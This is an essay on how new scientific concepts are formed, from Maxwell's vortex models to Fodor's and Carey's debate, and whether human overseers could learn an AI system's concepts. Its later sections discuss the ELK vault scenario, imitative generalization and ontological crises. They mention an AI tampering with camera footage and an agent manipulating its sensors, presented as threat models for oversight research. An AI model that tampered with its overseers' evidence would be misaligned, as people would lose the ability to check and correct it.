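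James Clerk Maxwell put Faraday's idea into mathematics in a paper of 1861–62 by imagining machinery that filled all of space. Nersessian divides his work into three successive models.

In the first model, space is full of spinning columns of fluid, or vortices. Faraday's lines of force behave like stretched elastic cords that also push one another apart. Vortices lying along these lines would likewise pull lengthwise and press sideways, because their spin throws the fluid outwards, making each column fatter and shorter. The model fitted the known laws of magnetic attraction, but nothing in it could represent an electric current. Neighbouring vortices that spin the same way would also rub against each other, because their surfaces move in opposite directions where they touch.

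Gears have the same problem, because two wheels that touch turn in opposite directions. Engineers put a third wheel, called an idle wheel, between them to make them turn the same way. In his second model, Maxwell put a layer of tiny round particles between the vortices to act as idle wheels. Howard (2012), in *Maxwell, Boltzmann, and Hertz on Models and Analogies in Physics*, quotes the passage in which Maxwell identifies the movement of these particles from place to place with an electric current.

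This let Maxwell explain Faraday's discovery that starting or stopping a current in one wire causes a brief current in a nearby wire. In an example, two horizontal wires lie one above the other, with vortices between them and more vortices above the upper wire.

1. Someone switches on the lower wire, and its particles move to the right.
2. The particles drag the bottoms of the vortices above them to the right, so the tops of those vortices move to the left.
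3. The tops push the particles in the upper wire to the left, which is a current in the opposite direction.
4. The upper wire resists this movement, so its particles soon only spin on the spot. They set the vortices above them turning until the vortices on both sides turn at the same rate.
5. Someone switches off the lower wire, and the vortices between the wires stop first. Those above the upper wire are still turning, and they drag its particles to the right. The second brief current therefore runs in the same direction as the original one.

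Maxwell still couldn't account for static electricity, and a rigid vortex had no way of passing rotation from its outside to its inside. In the third model he made the vortices elastic. The particles in an insulator can't travel, but an electric force can push them slightly out of place and distort the vortices. While the particles are shifting they count as a current, even though they don't go far. *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* relates how Maxwell used this conjecture about elasticity to add a term to Ampère's law, which connects magnetism with electric current. Modern physicists write the result as

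∇ × **B** = μ₀**J** + μ₀ε₀ ∂**E**/∂*t*

The left side describes how the magnetic field **B** curls around a point. On the right, **J** is the ordinary current, and Maxwell's added term depends on how fast the electric field **E** is changing. The constants μ₀ and ε₀ come from electrical measurements. With the added term, changing electric and magnetic fields can keep each other going as a wave that travels at speed 1/√(μ₀ε₀).

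Maxwell calculated the speed of waves in his elastic medium from measurements that Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had made with electrical apparatus. He got 193,088 miles a second, close to the 195,647 he had for the speed of light, and concluded that light was a wave in the same medium.

In 1865, 33 years after Faraday's sealed note, Maxwell published the equations again, deriving them from general principles about energy and motion without the vortices. Physicists later gave up the medium as well and came to treat the field as something that exists in its own right.

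Nersessian, in *Maxwell and "the Method of Physical Analogy"*, recalls her surprise at how many commentators had dismissed Maxwell's analogies as "merely suggestive". Maxwell often described analogies as an aid to understanding. The best evidence that he also reasoned with them is the extra term. He first arrived at it by working out what elastic vortices would do, and no experiment at the time required it. But physicists now derive the equations in other ways, so the models were not the only possible route to them.

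Maxwell's training also affected how he could reach the field equations. He had learned physical geometry in Scotland and mathematical physics at Cambridge, and his friend William Thomson was fond of analogies. Nersessian thinks French physicists didn't find the equations partly because they had different methods and assumptions.

### Hybrid models

Maxwell started with Newton's mechanics and ended with a concept that wasn't mechanical. Nersessian's explanation is that Maxwell reasoned with *hybrid models*, which take some of their constraints from the thing a scientist wants to understand and others from a subject the scientist already knows. A constraint is anything a model has to fit, such as the fact that an electric current and the magnetism it produces act at right angles. Nersessian (2002), in *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science*, treats a concept as a set of these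 constraints, so forming a new concept means arriving at a new set.

A hybrid model has constraints that neither of its source subjects had. When Maxwell combined magnetism with fluid mechanics, his vortices had to lie along lines of magnetic force, and he had to deal with friction between neighbouring vortices. He solved the friction problem by adding particles, which became the electric current in his model. In Nersessian's account, scientists build a model, work out how it would behave, compare it with the phenomenon and then change it, often many times.

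Psychologists usually study analogy by giving people a useful comparison. In a well-known experiment, people read about a general who captures a fortress by dividing his army, and then have to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Maxwell was given no such comparison and had to build the model he compared electricity with.

Scientists also need to know which details of a model to ignore. Anyone who draws a triangle has to draw a particular one, but can reason about it as though its angles were unspecified. Nersessian calls this generic abstraction. Newton did it when he treated both a planet and a cannonball as points with mass. Maxwell did something similar in his last step, when he kept the relations between energy and motion in his model and discarded the wheels.

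Charles Darwin's concept of natural selection also seems to combine two subjects, animal breeding and population. Darwin drew a branching tree of species in a notebook in 1837, read Thomas Malthus on population the next year, and had the main idea within about two years, though he didn't publish it until 1858. Breeders produce new varieties by choosing which animals mate. In Malthus's account, more creatures are born than can survive, but this produces no new varieties. Neither source included Darwin's idea that selection could happen without anyone choosing. Historians disagree about whether he got the idea partly from breeders or mainly used them to explain it later.

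Hybrid models are a good description of what Maxwell did, but a loose one that also fits many other inventions, including bad ones. The description can't be used to predict which combination will lead to a useful concept.

### What the episodes have in common

All of these scientists worked with words, drawings and equations on paper. Maxwell published a picture of his vortices and particles with written instructions for imagining it in motion. Nersessian argues that, besides saving memory, such drawings direct attention to the important parts and put related constraints next to each other. A word partly served the same purpose for Kepler, who used "soul" as a placeholder for the Sun's influence until he could describe it as a force.

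They also had data that didn't depend on the new idea. Tycho believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, so he had no reason to collect observations that would favour Kepler. Weber and Kohlrausch weren't trying to measure light. Independent data didn't guarantee progress, as the Florentine experimenters had good thermometers and still didn't separate heat from temperature. But Kepler could have kept his circular orbits if he hadn't had Tycho's figures. An overseer whose only information about a new concept comes from the system that uses it has no independent data to check it against.

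Much also stayed the same between the old concepts and the new ones. Tycho and Kepler could agree on where Mars was on a given night, and Black could have read a Florentine thermometer once he knew its scale. Kepler kept Aristotle's rule about force and speed, and Maxwell kept the laws that earlier physicists had found for charges and currents. This supports the view that incommensurability is usually local. Kepler could replace his concepts gradually, and he gave up constant speed years before he gave up circular orbits.

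### Useful concepts that were false

The force that Kepler thought pushed the planets along doesn't exist. In Newton's physics, a moving object keeps moving without a push, and the Sun only pulls the planets inwards. Kepler thought that the pushing force came from the Sun and that magnetism moved the planets in and out.

Kepler's idea that the Sun alone moved the planets was still productive. It gave him a reason to measure everything from the Sun itself, rather than from the centre of the Earth's orbit as Copernicus had, and to expect each planet to speed up as it got closer to the Sun. But it was also part of why he resisted elliptical orbits. An ellipse has two focal points, and it seemed arbitrary for the only cause of motion to sit at one of them.

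Caloric lasted longer. Its supporters thought it was a weightless fluid that nobody could create or destroy, which explained why the heat one object loses turns up in another. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low. He reasoned that a sound wave squeezes air too quickly for the released heat to escape, so the air becomes warmer and springier. In 1824 Sadi Carnot compared caloric in a steam engine to water falling over a mill wheel, and correctly concluded that the engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between.

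But rubbing two things together produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. Count Rumford reported in 1798 that he could keep water boiling with the heat from boring a cannon, and saw no sign of the heat running out. Still, most physicists didn't abandon caloric until about 1850, after James Joule had measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat.

Caloric theory was wrong about more than heat being a fluid. Its most useful assumption, that heat is never created or destroyed, was also false, as friction showed. The assumption works well when people mix hot and cold liquids but badly when they drill metal, so someone who had tested it only on liquids would have had good reason to trust it and would still have been wrong about the cannon.

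The same applies to an overseer who learns a concept from a machine and judges it by its usefulness. If predictions made with the concept keep coming true, the overseer can rely on it in similar cases. But that doesn't show that the concept refers to anything real or that it will work in new kinds of cases, and a dangerous plan may well be a new kind of case. People may not make this distinction without help. The Nuffield Foundation's *Teaching About Science* uses Maxwell's vortices in lessons because students tend to assume that every feature of a scientific model matches a feature of the world. Maxwell himself called his model "imaginary", according to Physics World.

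### Failures

Historians choose these episodes because they turned out well and left good records. Gentner and colleagues picked Kepler partly because he used many analogies and wrote openly about his mistakes. Studying people like him can show that analogies sometimes lead to new concepts, but not how often they do.

Alchemists also used analogies constantly, but they failed for centuries. Alchemy was the leading approach to natural phenomena in medieval Europe and was still influential in Kepler's lifetime. Gentner and colleagues think the alchemists failed where Kepler succeeded because of how they made comparisons. The alchemists let one thing stand for several others at once and valued richness over consistency, whereas Kepler tried to match each part of one subject with a single part of the other. Kepler himself complained about the alchemists' approach, and accused the mystic Robert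 Fludd of enjoying incomprehensible picture puzzles. But Kepler also had Tycho's observations, and it is hard to say how much of his success was due to careful comparison and how much to better data.

In one study, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar avoided some of the problem by watching molecular biologists at work without knowing what they would discover. The laboratories that made the most progress used many different analogies. But most of these were between similar things, such as two related organisms, and they mainly helped the biologists fill in a framework they already had.

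Kepler's physics could easily have failed too. Even his old teacher Michael Maestlin rejected it, and Galileo still believed that planets move in circles after receiving Kepler's evidence. According to Gingerich, the theory survived because Kepler's tables predicted the planets' positions so well.

Nersessian gives a modern example of a concept that held people back. Her research group spent two years observing a laboratory that was trying to teach a dish of living rat neurons on a grid of 64 electrodes. The neurons kept producing bursts of electrical activity across the whole dish. The laboratory's researchers borrowed the concept of noise from engineering and decided that the bursts were interference. They spent over a year finding out how to quiet the bursts, but when they succeeded, the neurons still didn't learn.

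One of the researchers then built a computer simulation of a dish, based at first on published data from other laboratories, and found a way to display its activity as it spread. The group saw that the bursts followed a small number of recurring patterns. They realised that bursts could also be signals, which helped them work out how to train the neurons.

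## The objection that no new concept can be learned

Both Maxwell and children learning to count seem to gain the ability to think things they couldn't think before. Jerry Fodor argued that nobody could gain it by learning. He first published the argument in 1975 and revised it several times over the next three decades. In outline, it has five steps.

1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what the concept covers and testing it against evidence.
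2. People can state a hypothesis only in concepts they already have.
3. So anyone who can state the correct hypothesis already has either the concept itself or the parts that make it up.
4. Combining parts that someone already has produces nothing they could not already have expressed.
5. So learning cannot add to anyone's expressive power.

In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis (2002) explain the argument with a typical psychology experiment. The experimenter shows someone a series of cards and asks whether each is "flurg". The word means green, but the participant doesn't know this. She correctly says that a green circle is flurg and guesses that the word means "circular", but then learns that a red circle isn't flurg. Eventually she tries "green" and gets every card right. She could only try "green" because she already had that concept, so she has learned what a word means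 without gaining a new concept.

Most people would accept this about green. In 1981 Fodor extended it to nearly every concept that has its own word, because he thought hardly any of them could be built from simpler ones. For example, painting something can't be defined as covering it with paint, because if a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders, nobody has painted them. Adding that someone must do it on purpose doesn't fix the definition. Michelangelo covered the Sistine Chapel ceiling with paint on purpose, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. If concepts like this have no parts, nobody can assemble them. Fodor concluded that they must be innate, even the concept of a carburettor.

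Many philosophers found this absurd. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared the brain for carburettors. Laurence and Margolis think his objection is a reason to reject the conclusion but doesn't show where the argument goes wrong, just as crossing a room doesn't solve Zeno's paradox about motion. Rule and Piantadosi quote Fodor himself admitting in the 1981 paper that he wasn't convinced.

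Fodor later decided that even concepts with definitions can't be learned. In the 2005 talk that Niyogi and Snedeker transcribed, his example was the concept of a bachelor. To test the hypothesis that a bachelor is an unmarried man, a learner has to think about being an unmarried man. In Fodor's view, anyone who can think about that already has the concept of a bachelor.

### Learning without the right hypothesis

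One reply is that people can form a hypothesis by luck. Someone who presses random buttons might open a safe without having been able to open it whenever they liked. Deigan argues in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) that Fodor overlooked this difference. Many computer models of learning generate hypotheses at random and keep the ones that fit. If people do the same, a learner might come across the right hypothesis by chance and only then become able to think of it at will. This is a good answer to step 3, but it doesn't affect step 4, because every hypothesis such a model can generate is a combination of the pieces it started with.

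Laurence and Margolis argue that people can also learn concepts that have no parts. They borrow Fodor's own theory of meaning, in which a mental symbol means "dog" because dogs reliably bring it to mind, whatever else the person believes about dogs. A child who sees a dog for the first time might remember its shape and assume that animals of that shape share some hidden nature. This would be enough for dogs to bring a new symbol to mind, and the child wouldn't need a hypothesis about what dogs are.

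In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey agrees that people can gain concepts this way, but points out that it doesn't explain how someone who couldn't yet think about subatomic particles could learn that a quark is a kind of subatomic particle. Unlike dogs, quarks can't be seen. The concept an overseer lacks is probably more like "quark", since people would likely already have any concept they could learn by looking.

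### A counting system that loops

A more specific objection concerns counting, which is Carey's main example. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine three-year-old twins called Fran and Jan. Both can recite the number words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. They notice that each of these words refers to one more thing than the word before and guess that this is true of every number word, which is the inductive leap in Carey's account.

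Fran then learns to count in the usual way, but a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan to start again after "nine".

| Cookies on the plate | Fran says | Jan says |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | three | three |
| 9 | nine | nine |
| 10 | ten | none |
| 11 | eleven | one |
| 21 | twenty-one | one |

Jan gives the remainder after dividing by ten, much as a clock starts again after twelve. She never breaks the rule that both girls guessed, because she moves on to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But her numbers are not the natural numbers, because there are only ten of them and the one that should come first also comes right after "nine". So guessing the rule can't be enough to give a child the concept of natural numbers.

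Philosophers have long known that any limited set of observations fits many rules. Rips and colleagues say their objection is different because the twins aren't choosing between two rules. When they make their guess, neither has learned what to say after "nine", so "the next word" doesn't yet mean anything beyond that point. Fran ends up with the right concept because other people teach her a list of words that already has the right structure.

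Rips and colleagues consider what would rule out Jan's system. They give three conditions, based on the work of the nineteenth-century mathematician Richard Dedekind:

- There is a first number, which doesn't come after any other.
- Two different numbers never have the same next number.
- Nothing is a number unless you can reach it from the first one by repeatedly moving to the next.

Jan's loop breaks the first condition. But Rips and colleagues argue that a child who had worked out all three conditions would already have the concept of natural numbers and would not need the leap.

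Margolis and Laurence, who also answered Fodor, reply in *How to learn the natural numbers* (2008) that this story is wrong to start by saying only that "two" refers to *a* property of pairs. Pairs have many properties, including that of containing 2 or 12 or 22 things. If a child takes "two" to mean exactly two, and each later word to mean exactly one more than the last, the words can't loop, because "one" can't also mean eleven. The child also doesn't need to know Dedekind's conditions. People can think about numbers without knowing the axioms that numbers obey, just as they can think about water without knowing that it is H₂O.

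This convincingly answers the story about Jan, but it requires children to know exactly what one, two and three are before they make the leap. Margolis and Laurence argue that neither of the infant's two systems for tracking quantities can supply this knowledge. They suggest that people are born with a small "number module", which counts the objects someone is tracking and activates a different signal for one, two, three or perhaps four. They admit that this is speculative. Carey instead thinks children get the exact meanings partly from grammar.

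According to Pantsar's *Bootstrapping of integer concepts* (2021), Rips and colleagues replied in 2008 that even if children know exactly what the first few words mean, they could still continue the list in the wrong way. Jacob Beck, a philosopher who defends Carey, thinks this objection is now just the general problem of induction, which affects every theory of learning.

Pantsar thinks a child could also go wrong in a more realistic way. Large quantities are harder to tell apart than small ones, so each successive number word could come to cover a wider range. "Four" might mean 4, the next word 5 or 6, and the one after that 7, 8 or 9. He argues that culture prevents this, because children grow up among people who count things one at a time and correct their mistakes.

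An overseer learning a machine's concept could have the same problem as Jan. If they learned it from a few simple cases, they might have learned a different concept that also fits those cases. The mistake could go unnoticed until a case came up where the two concepts differ, just as nobody could tell the twins apart until there were ten cookies on the plate.

### The charge of circularity

Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, makes the more basic objection to Carey that people can't learn from an analogy unless they understand it. As Pantsar explains, a child seems to need the idea of "one greater than" to see how the count list resembles a series of growing sets, but that idea is part of what the analogy was supposed to provide. Rey also argues that infinitely many hypotheses fit the few sets a child has counted, and the child can choose between them only if their mind can already express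 them.

Beck answers, in Pantsar's account, that a mind can follow a rule without having a concept of it. Someone who knows that it is raining, and that if it rains the match is off, will conclude that the match is off. They follow a rule of logic without having to think about it. Similarly, an infant may match the toys in a box with the toys they remember, one for one. The infant has a mental symbol for each toy but none for "one for one", because the matching is built into the way their mind uses the symbols.

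Counting games add constraints from outside, since adults say "three" when there are three things. Beck thinks these constraints together give the first four number words their meanings before the child draws any analogy. The child can then see that each word means one more than the last, without having started with a concept of "one greater than".

Carey's response is similar. She doubts that three-year-olds who have just learned to count have any mental symbol for the relation between a number and the next one. Their knowledge is contained in the counting procedure, which is a skill. This would explain why many children who pass the give-N test don't know that neighbouring numbers differ by one. But it also means they acquire the full concept later, and Carey accepts that this takes many more episodes of bootstrapping.

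Hybrid models, which Nersessian used to explain Maxwell's work, may be another source of new content. A child might build one by combining a memorised list of words with mental images of small sets. But nobody has described precisely how a learner chooses what to combine. A follower of Fodor could also say that the combination was possible from the start, so the child's mind can't express anything it couldn't express before.

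Rey accepts that learning can increase a child's "functioning psychological expressive power", meaning what the child can actually think. He denies that it increases the child's semantic expressive power, meaning what the child's mind could represent in principle. He doubts that any evidence about when children start to show a concept could show what their minds could represent in principle. If he is right, Rey and Carey could agree about everything a teacher might observe and still disagree about semantic expressive power.

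In *Number nativism* (2025), Sam Clarke uses evidence from children to defend the view that people are born able to represent exact natural numbers. He draws on the linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, which says that children adopt a grammatical rule for *N* words only if it has no more than *N*/ln *N* exceptions. For nine words the limit is about 4.1, so children should accept a rule with four exceptions but not one with five. Clarke argues that such a precise limit would be hard to explain unless children represented the numbers exactly.

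If Clarke is right, children who learn to count are connecting words with numbers they could already represent, and Carey loses her best example. But Beck's point applies here too, because a mind might respond to an exact limit without having a concept of any number. Clarke's argument also doesn't extend to concepts such as density, for which nobody has found a similar innate system.

### Learning and translation

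Carey holds that the old and new systems can be incommensurable. Rips and Hespos (2011), in *Rebooting the bootstrap argument*, ask how this can be true if bootstrapping leads from one to the other. The steps that take a learner to the new system should also show how to translate between the two.

Carey replies that translating means saying the same thing in a language someone already has, as when we translate "Je suis heureux" as "I am happy", whereas bootstrapping means building a new language. This seems right. The boxes and dots can lead a pupil from a single notion of heaviness to separate ideas of weight and density, but the teacher never finds a phrase about heaviness that means "density".

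Rips and Hespos also ask how Carey can tell a change of meaning from a change of belief. Her answer is only partial. She thinks that a small subset of a person's beliefs about a thing determines what their concept of it means, and that the rest can change without affecting that meaning. But she expects that different kinds of concept will need different accounts of which beliefs those are.

### What this means for an overseer

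Fodor denied that people *learn* new concepts, but not that they come to have them, so his argument doesn't show that trying to teach an overseer a new concept is pointless. He thought experience might trigger concepts in a way similar to imprinting, in which some animals become attached to whatever they see soon after birth. In the 2005 talk he said that even Descartes, who believed in innate ideas, knew that an infant locked in a closet wouldn't come out speaking English.

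So a concept an overseer lacks might be latent, and the right experience could bring it out. Or it might be a combination of concepts they already have, which they could put together with help. Either way, after the lessons the overseer could judge something they couldn't judge before. Someone planning the lessons doesn't need to know whether Fodor would call this learning.

The dispute could still affect how a teacher plans lessons. If Carey is right, the teacher should introduce the new terms first and then provide models that give them meaning. If a concept only needs a trigger, the trigger may have no logical connection to the concept, and the teacher might have to find it by trial and error. Rule and Piantadosi mention that one of Fodor's supporters, Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, takes the speed at which children learn words as evidence that they already have the concepts. By the same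 reasoning, the years children spend learning fractions are evidence that they don't already have some concepts.

Fodor's last version of his theory, from 2008, is more worrying for oversight. He suggested that people learn a rough stereotype from examples, and that the brain then settles on a nearby concept. He thought biology determines which concepts the brain can settle on, at least to begin with. If a machine's concept were not among these, an overseer who studied many examples of it might settle on a familiar human concept nearby and believe they had understood.

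### Concepts too large for people, or closed to them

Even if Fodor is wrong, people might be unable to understand the transistor attack on the vault, for example because the concept is too big.

Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are Turing-universal, meaning that with unlimited time and memory they could carry out any computation a computer can. Alan Turing based his abstract machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. People can also learn to use and reason about systems that are themselves universal, some of which have fewer than two dozen rules. If concepts are computations, as Rule and Piantadosi believe, people can already express every possible concept in principle. Carey's claim that children's expressive power grows would then be true only in practice.

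But people can compute far less in practice than in principle. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. A person who did one every second would need more than 6,000 years, and might not understand the result. Rule and Piantadosi claim that people can also analyse any computation they can carry out. But people's ability to reason about very simple universal systems is weak evidence that they could analyse a very large one.

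People can get around some memory limits by *chunking*, which means naming a group of things and then treating it as a single thing. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once. It can't form a six-symbol concept directly, but it can name two groups of three symbols and then combine the two names. If each name could stand for five symbols, this mind could form concepts made from 25 symbols, and if it then named groups of five names, it could form concepts made from 125.

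Chunking works less well for a concept that has thousands of unrelated details, because the person would still have to learn every chunk and could rarely reuse one. Christiano and colleagues worry about this kind of messy concept. Each detail might be easy to understand, but there might still be too many for anyone to remember.

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn described a different limit. He called a mind closed to some feature of the world if its ways of forming concepts could never lead to an understanding of it. Monkeys can't understand electrons, and he saw no reason to think humans are exempt from such limits. He suggested that we may never understand how the brain produces consciousness, although the explanation might seem simple to a different kind of mind. If an AI system used a concept that our minds could never form, even a short explanation wouldn't help us understand it.

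The physicist David Deutsch rejects this idea. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything anyone can explain. Other minds might have more memory or work faster, but people can make up for that with writing and computers. He thinks believing in things that are explicable but forever beyond us is like believing in the supernatural.

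McGinn's comparison with animals shows that some minds have limits, but monkeys don't have language, writing or mathematics, and these may make human minds different in kind. Turing's work gives Deutsch's view some support if understanding something is a matter of carrying out the right computation. But Deutsch doesn't say how long understanding would take, and an overseer who needed a hundred years to understand a plan would be no better off than one who could never understand it.

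Evidence could count against McGinn more easily than for him. Human minds aren't closed to a concept if even one person learns it, but if everyone fails, the teaching may have been bad or too short. Many people never grasp fractions, even though human minds can learn them.

To find out whether size is the problem, researchers could test whether concepts become harder to learn as their shortest descriptions get longer, and whether better notation makes them easier. To show closure, they would need to find a concept that has a short description and that a small AI model can learn, but that people still can't grasp after years of good teaching. McGinn's example can't be tested this way, because nobody has a concept that explains consciousness.

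The results would also depend on what counts as grasping a concept. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but anyone who knows that a square has 4 corners and an ordinary cube has 8 can work out that a four-dimensional cube has 16. Similarly, an overseer might reason correctly with a machine's concept without being able to picture what it refers to.

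## The objection that machines will learn faster than people can follow

People might be able to learn a machine's concepts, but doing so might take more resources than they have. Christiano and colleagues make this argument in a game where a "builder" proposes a way to train an AI system so that people can find out what it knows, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method would fail. The situation has to be possible but doesn't have to be likely, and after one good counterexample the builder has to look for another method.

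For simplicity, the game uses a Bayes net to represent what a person or machine understands. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a feature of the world and arrows show which features depend on which. A person's net for the vault might have a node for whether a robber came in, with arrows to nodes for whether the diamond is in the room and what the camera shows. The transistor attack depends on nodes that are in no person's net. Learning a concept means adding or changing nodes.

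### Using AI to speed up science

The builder first suggests helping people gain the missing nodes. People already extend their understanding by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". The researchers see no reason to think that ordinary science could keep up with an AI system that learned extremely quickly, but AI assistants could do much of the work and explain the results. Someone who had learned the physics of transistors this way could stage the attack during training and correctly record that the diamond was gone.

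The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy. One idea is to make them safe by training them only on tasks that people can keep splitting until each piece is small enough to check. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure this would work but assume for the sake of argument that it does.

The breaker replies that science may be a less efficient way to gain some kinds of knowledge than gradient descent, the method that trained the vault's system. Gradient descent makes a huge number of small adjustments to the numbers inside a neural network, each in a direction that reduces its errors. Nobody has to understand these adjustments, whereas science advances by steps that people understand. There is no particular reason why the two processes should take the same effort to gain the same knowledge, and either might be more efficient, depending on the kind of knowledge. If gradient descent is more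 efficient for the kind of knowledge the system has, training assistants that can pass all of it on to people could take far more computation than training the system did.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shape a protein folds into. They find it very plausible that training a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does would cost much more than training a more powerful version of AlphaFold. A predictor only has to get the shape right, but an explainer also has to find reasons that people can follow, and there may be no short ones. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on it, and all anyone knows about the networks is that their predictions are good.

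Nobody has measured this difference in efficiency. Christiano and colleagues say only that it looks plausible, and they don't rule out someone showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

### Why the extra cost matters

They will accept only a *competitive* solution, meaning one that needs only a little more computation than training the same system without it. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation used to train the system. The system must also stay about as fast and as good at its job. The builder therefore can't easily win by forcing the system to think in human concepts from the start, because the system might then make worse predictions.

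They require this because they expect other people to build the cheaper system. If AI systems that choose incomprehensible plans work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to use them, whatever the risk. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many of the things their AI could do.

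*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) points out that cost hardly matters in the vault story. The title refers to debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated distillation and amplification, which also breaks hard questions into easier ones. The essay imagines a man whose diamond has vanished from the cheapest vault on the market. His friends had warned him not to trust it, but he told them they were wasting money by paying five times as much for a vault based on debate. He loses nothing if someone else protects a diamond more cheaply, so he should have paid for enough computation to understand his own vault. The essay also suggests using debate to choose the vault's actions, so that people would never have to catch up with a system they don't understand.

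This is a good objection to the story but a weaker one to the argument, because the essay accepts that cost could be crucial in a race between AI companies. The objection still shows that the argument depends on how companies and governments behave. If every developer had to spend five times as much, none would lose out to a rival by doing so, but none could spend a million times as much. Christiano and colleagues don't estimate how large the gap in cost would be.

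### Searching for better concepts

The builder's next proposal, *imitative generalization*, is that if gradient descent is such a good way to learn about the world, people could use it to choose their own concepts. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains the proposal with photographs of dogs.

Suppose nobody on a project can recognise dog breeds, but they have one set of dog photos labelled by breed and another set with no labels. Every husky in the labelled set is standing on snow, while some in the unlabelled set are on grass. An ordinary network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". This rule fits the labelled photos perfectly but fails on photos of huskies on grass. Imitative generalization tries to avoid this mistake.

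1. People judge how plausible different written instructions are. They find "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" much more believable than a rule about white pixels. A model learns to predict these judgements.
2. People also judge how likely a label is for a given photo if certain instructions are correct. A second model learns to predict those judgements.
3. A computer uses both models to search for the instructions with the highest score.
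4. People read the winning instructions and use them to label some of the new photos.
5. Another model learns to copy their labels, so that it can do the rest.

If *z* is a set of instructions, *x* a photo and *y* its label, the score is

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions, and the second adds up how well the instructions fit each labelled photo. The rules about wolves and white pixels have the same second term, so the choice between them depends on the first. The result should be close to what people would conclude if they could study all the photos themselves.

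In the vault example, *z* is a change to people's Bayes net, and gradient descent searches for the change that would most improve their predictions of what the camera will show. The search can use as much computation as it took to train the vault's system. If it works, people get the best concepts that gradient descent can find with that much computation, rather than the best that science can find.

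Barnes calls this "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and *Notes on Learning the Prior*, which discusses the same idea under another name, treats it as an instructive exercise. A major difficulty is writing *z* in a form people can use. Describing a dog breed in words is hard, and it is much less clear how to write usable instructions about protein folding. Barnes suggests that *z* could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A blind person could then label photos by checking which parts were active, such as those for floppy ears or a fluffy coat, without doing calculations on every pixel. But the notes could be wrong, because a part that detects snow would fit the labelled photos just as well if its note read "husky". Barnes hopes that people would reject such a note when they saw that ears, tail and coat did not affect that part.

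### When familiar concepts disappear

Christiano and colleagues assume that people can solve these difficulties, but the breaker still has a counterexample. The builder hoped for a change that explained transistors without altering the concepts "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the net that predicts best has no nodes for diamonds or robbers. It might also keep the words but change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted this net could predict what the camera would show next, but they couldn't tell whether the diamond was safe.

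People's preference for familiar concepts gives little protection against this. Suppose they find the strange net 1,000 times less plausible than one that includes diamonds, but the strange net gives each observation a 1% higher probability. After 1,000 observations, its advantage in prediction is a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, which outweighs the initial factor of 1,000 against it. Years of camera footage would contain far more than 1,000 observations.

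In a deliberately silly example, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the best way to train a very intelligent AI is to reward it for making delicious cakes. They want people to be able to use the AI's knowledge for other purposes. But the most helpful instructions might amount to "Run this physics simulation, it's great". People could follow those instructions and bake superb cakes without knowing whether anyone would survive the process.

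*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had already pointed out that a goal can lose its meaning in the same way when a machine changes its ontology. The paper describes an AI agent whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, it can no longer tell which states of the world meet its goal. A member of the ARC team noted the similarity between the two problems in the discussion under ARC's announcement of its 2021 report.

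One possible solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same whatever theory the agent believes, but de Blanc points out that the agent might then manipulate its sensors. Overseers who had lost the concept of a diamond would face the same problem, because they could judge only the footage, which the vault's system can tamper with.

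He proposes translating the goal instead. A function *U* gives the value of each state in the old ontology, and a function φ matches each state in the new ontology with a state in the old one, or with a mixture of several. Applying φ and then *U* gives the value of each new state. To find φ, a program searches for translations in both directions that let each ontology reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

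He tested this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five. The program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. So the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as a person would expect.

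This worked because the two corridors are so alike. The method applies only to models with a limited number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. A human ontology and a machine's might also have much less in common than two corridors do.

The history of science gives some reason to expect familiar concepts would survive. Physicists gave up caloric but kept temperature, and Tycho and Kepler meant the same planet by "Mars". But those scientists were choosing between theories that people had invented and could use. A search that mainly rewards accurate prediction might keep the concept "diamond" only if that concept helps predict the camera footage.

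### A match that might "click into place"

Christiano and colleagues don't think the builder has lost yet. People could not have discovered the strange net by themselves, but once they have it they can watch it make predictions. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the program by aliens who are simulating our universe, along with a computer to run it and a way to turn its output into video. Working out the rules by science might have taken people tens of thousands of years, but with the program they might find out much sooner which parts of it correspond to everyday things. The true match might be obvious once they found it, and their understanding might "click into place", perhaps after "a mere few years".

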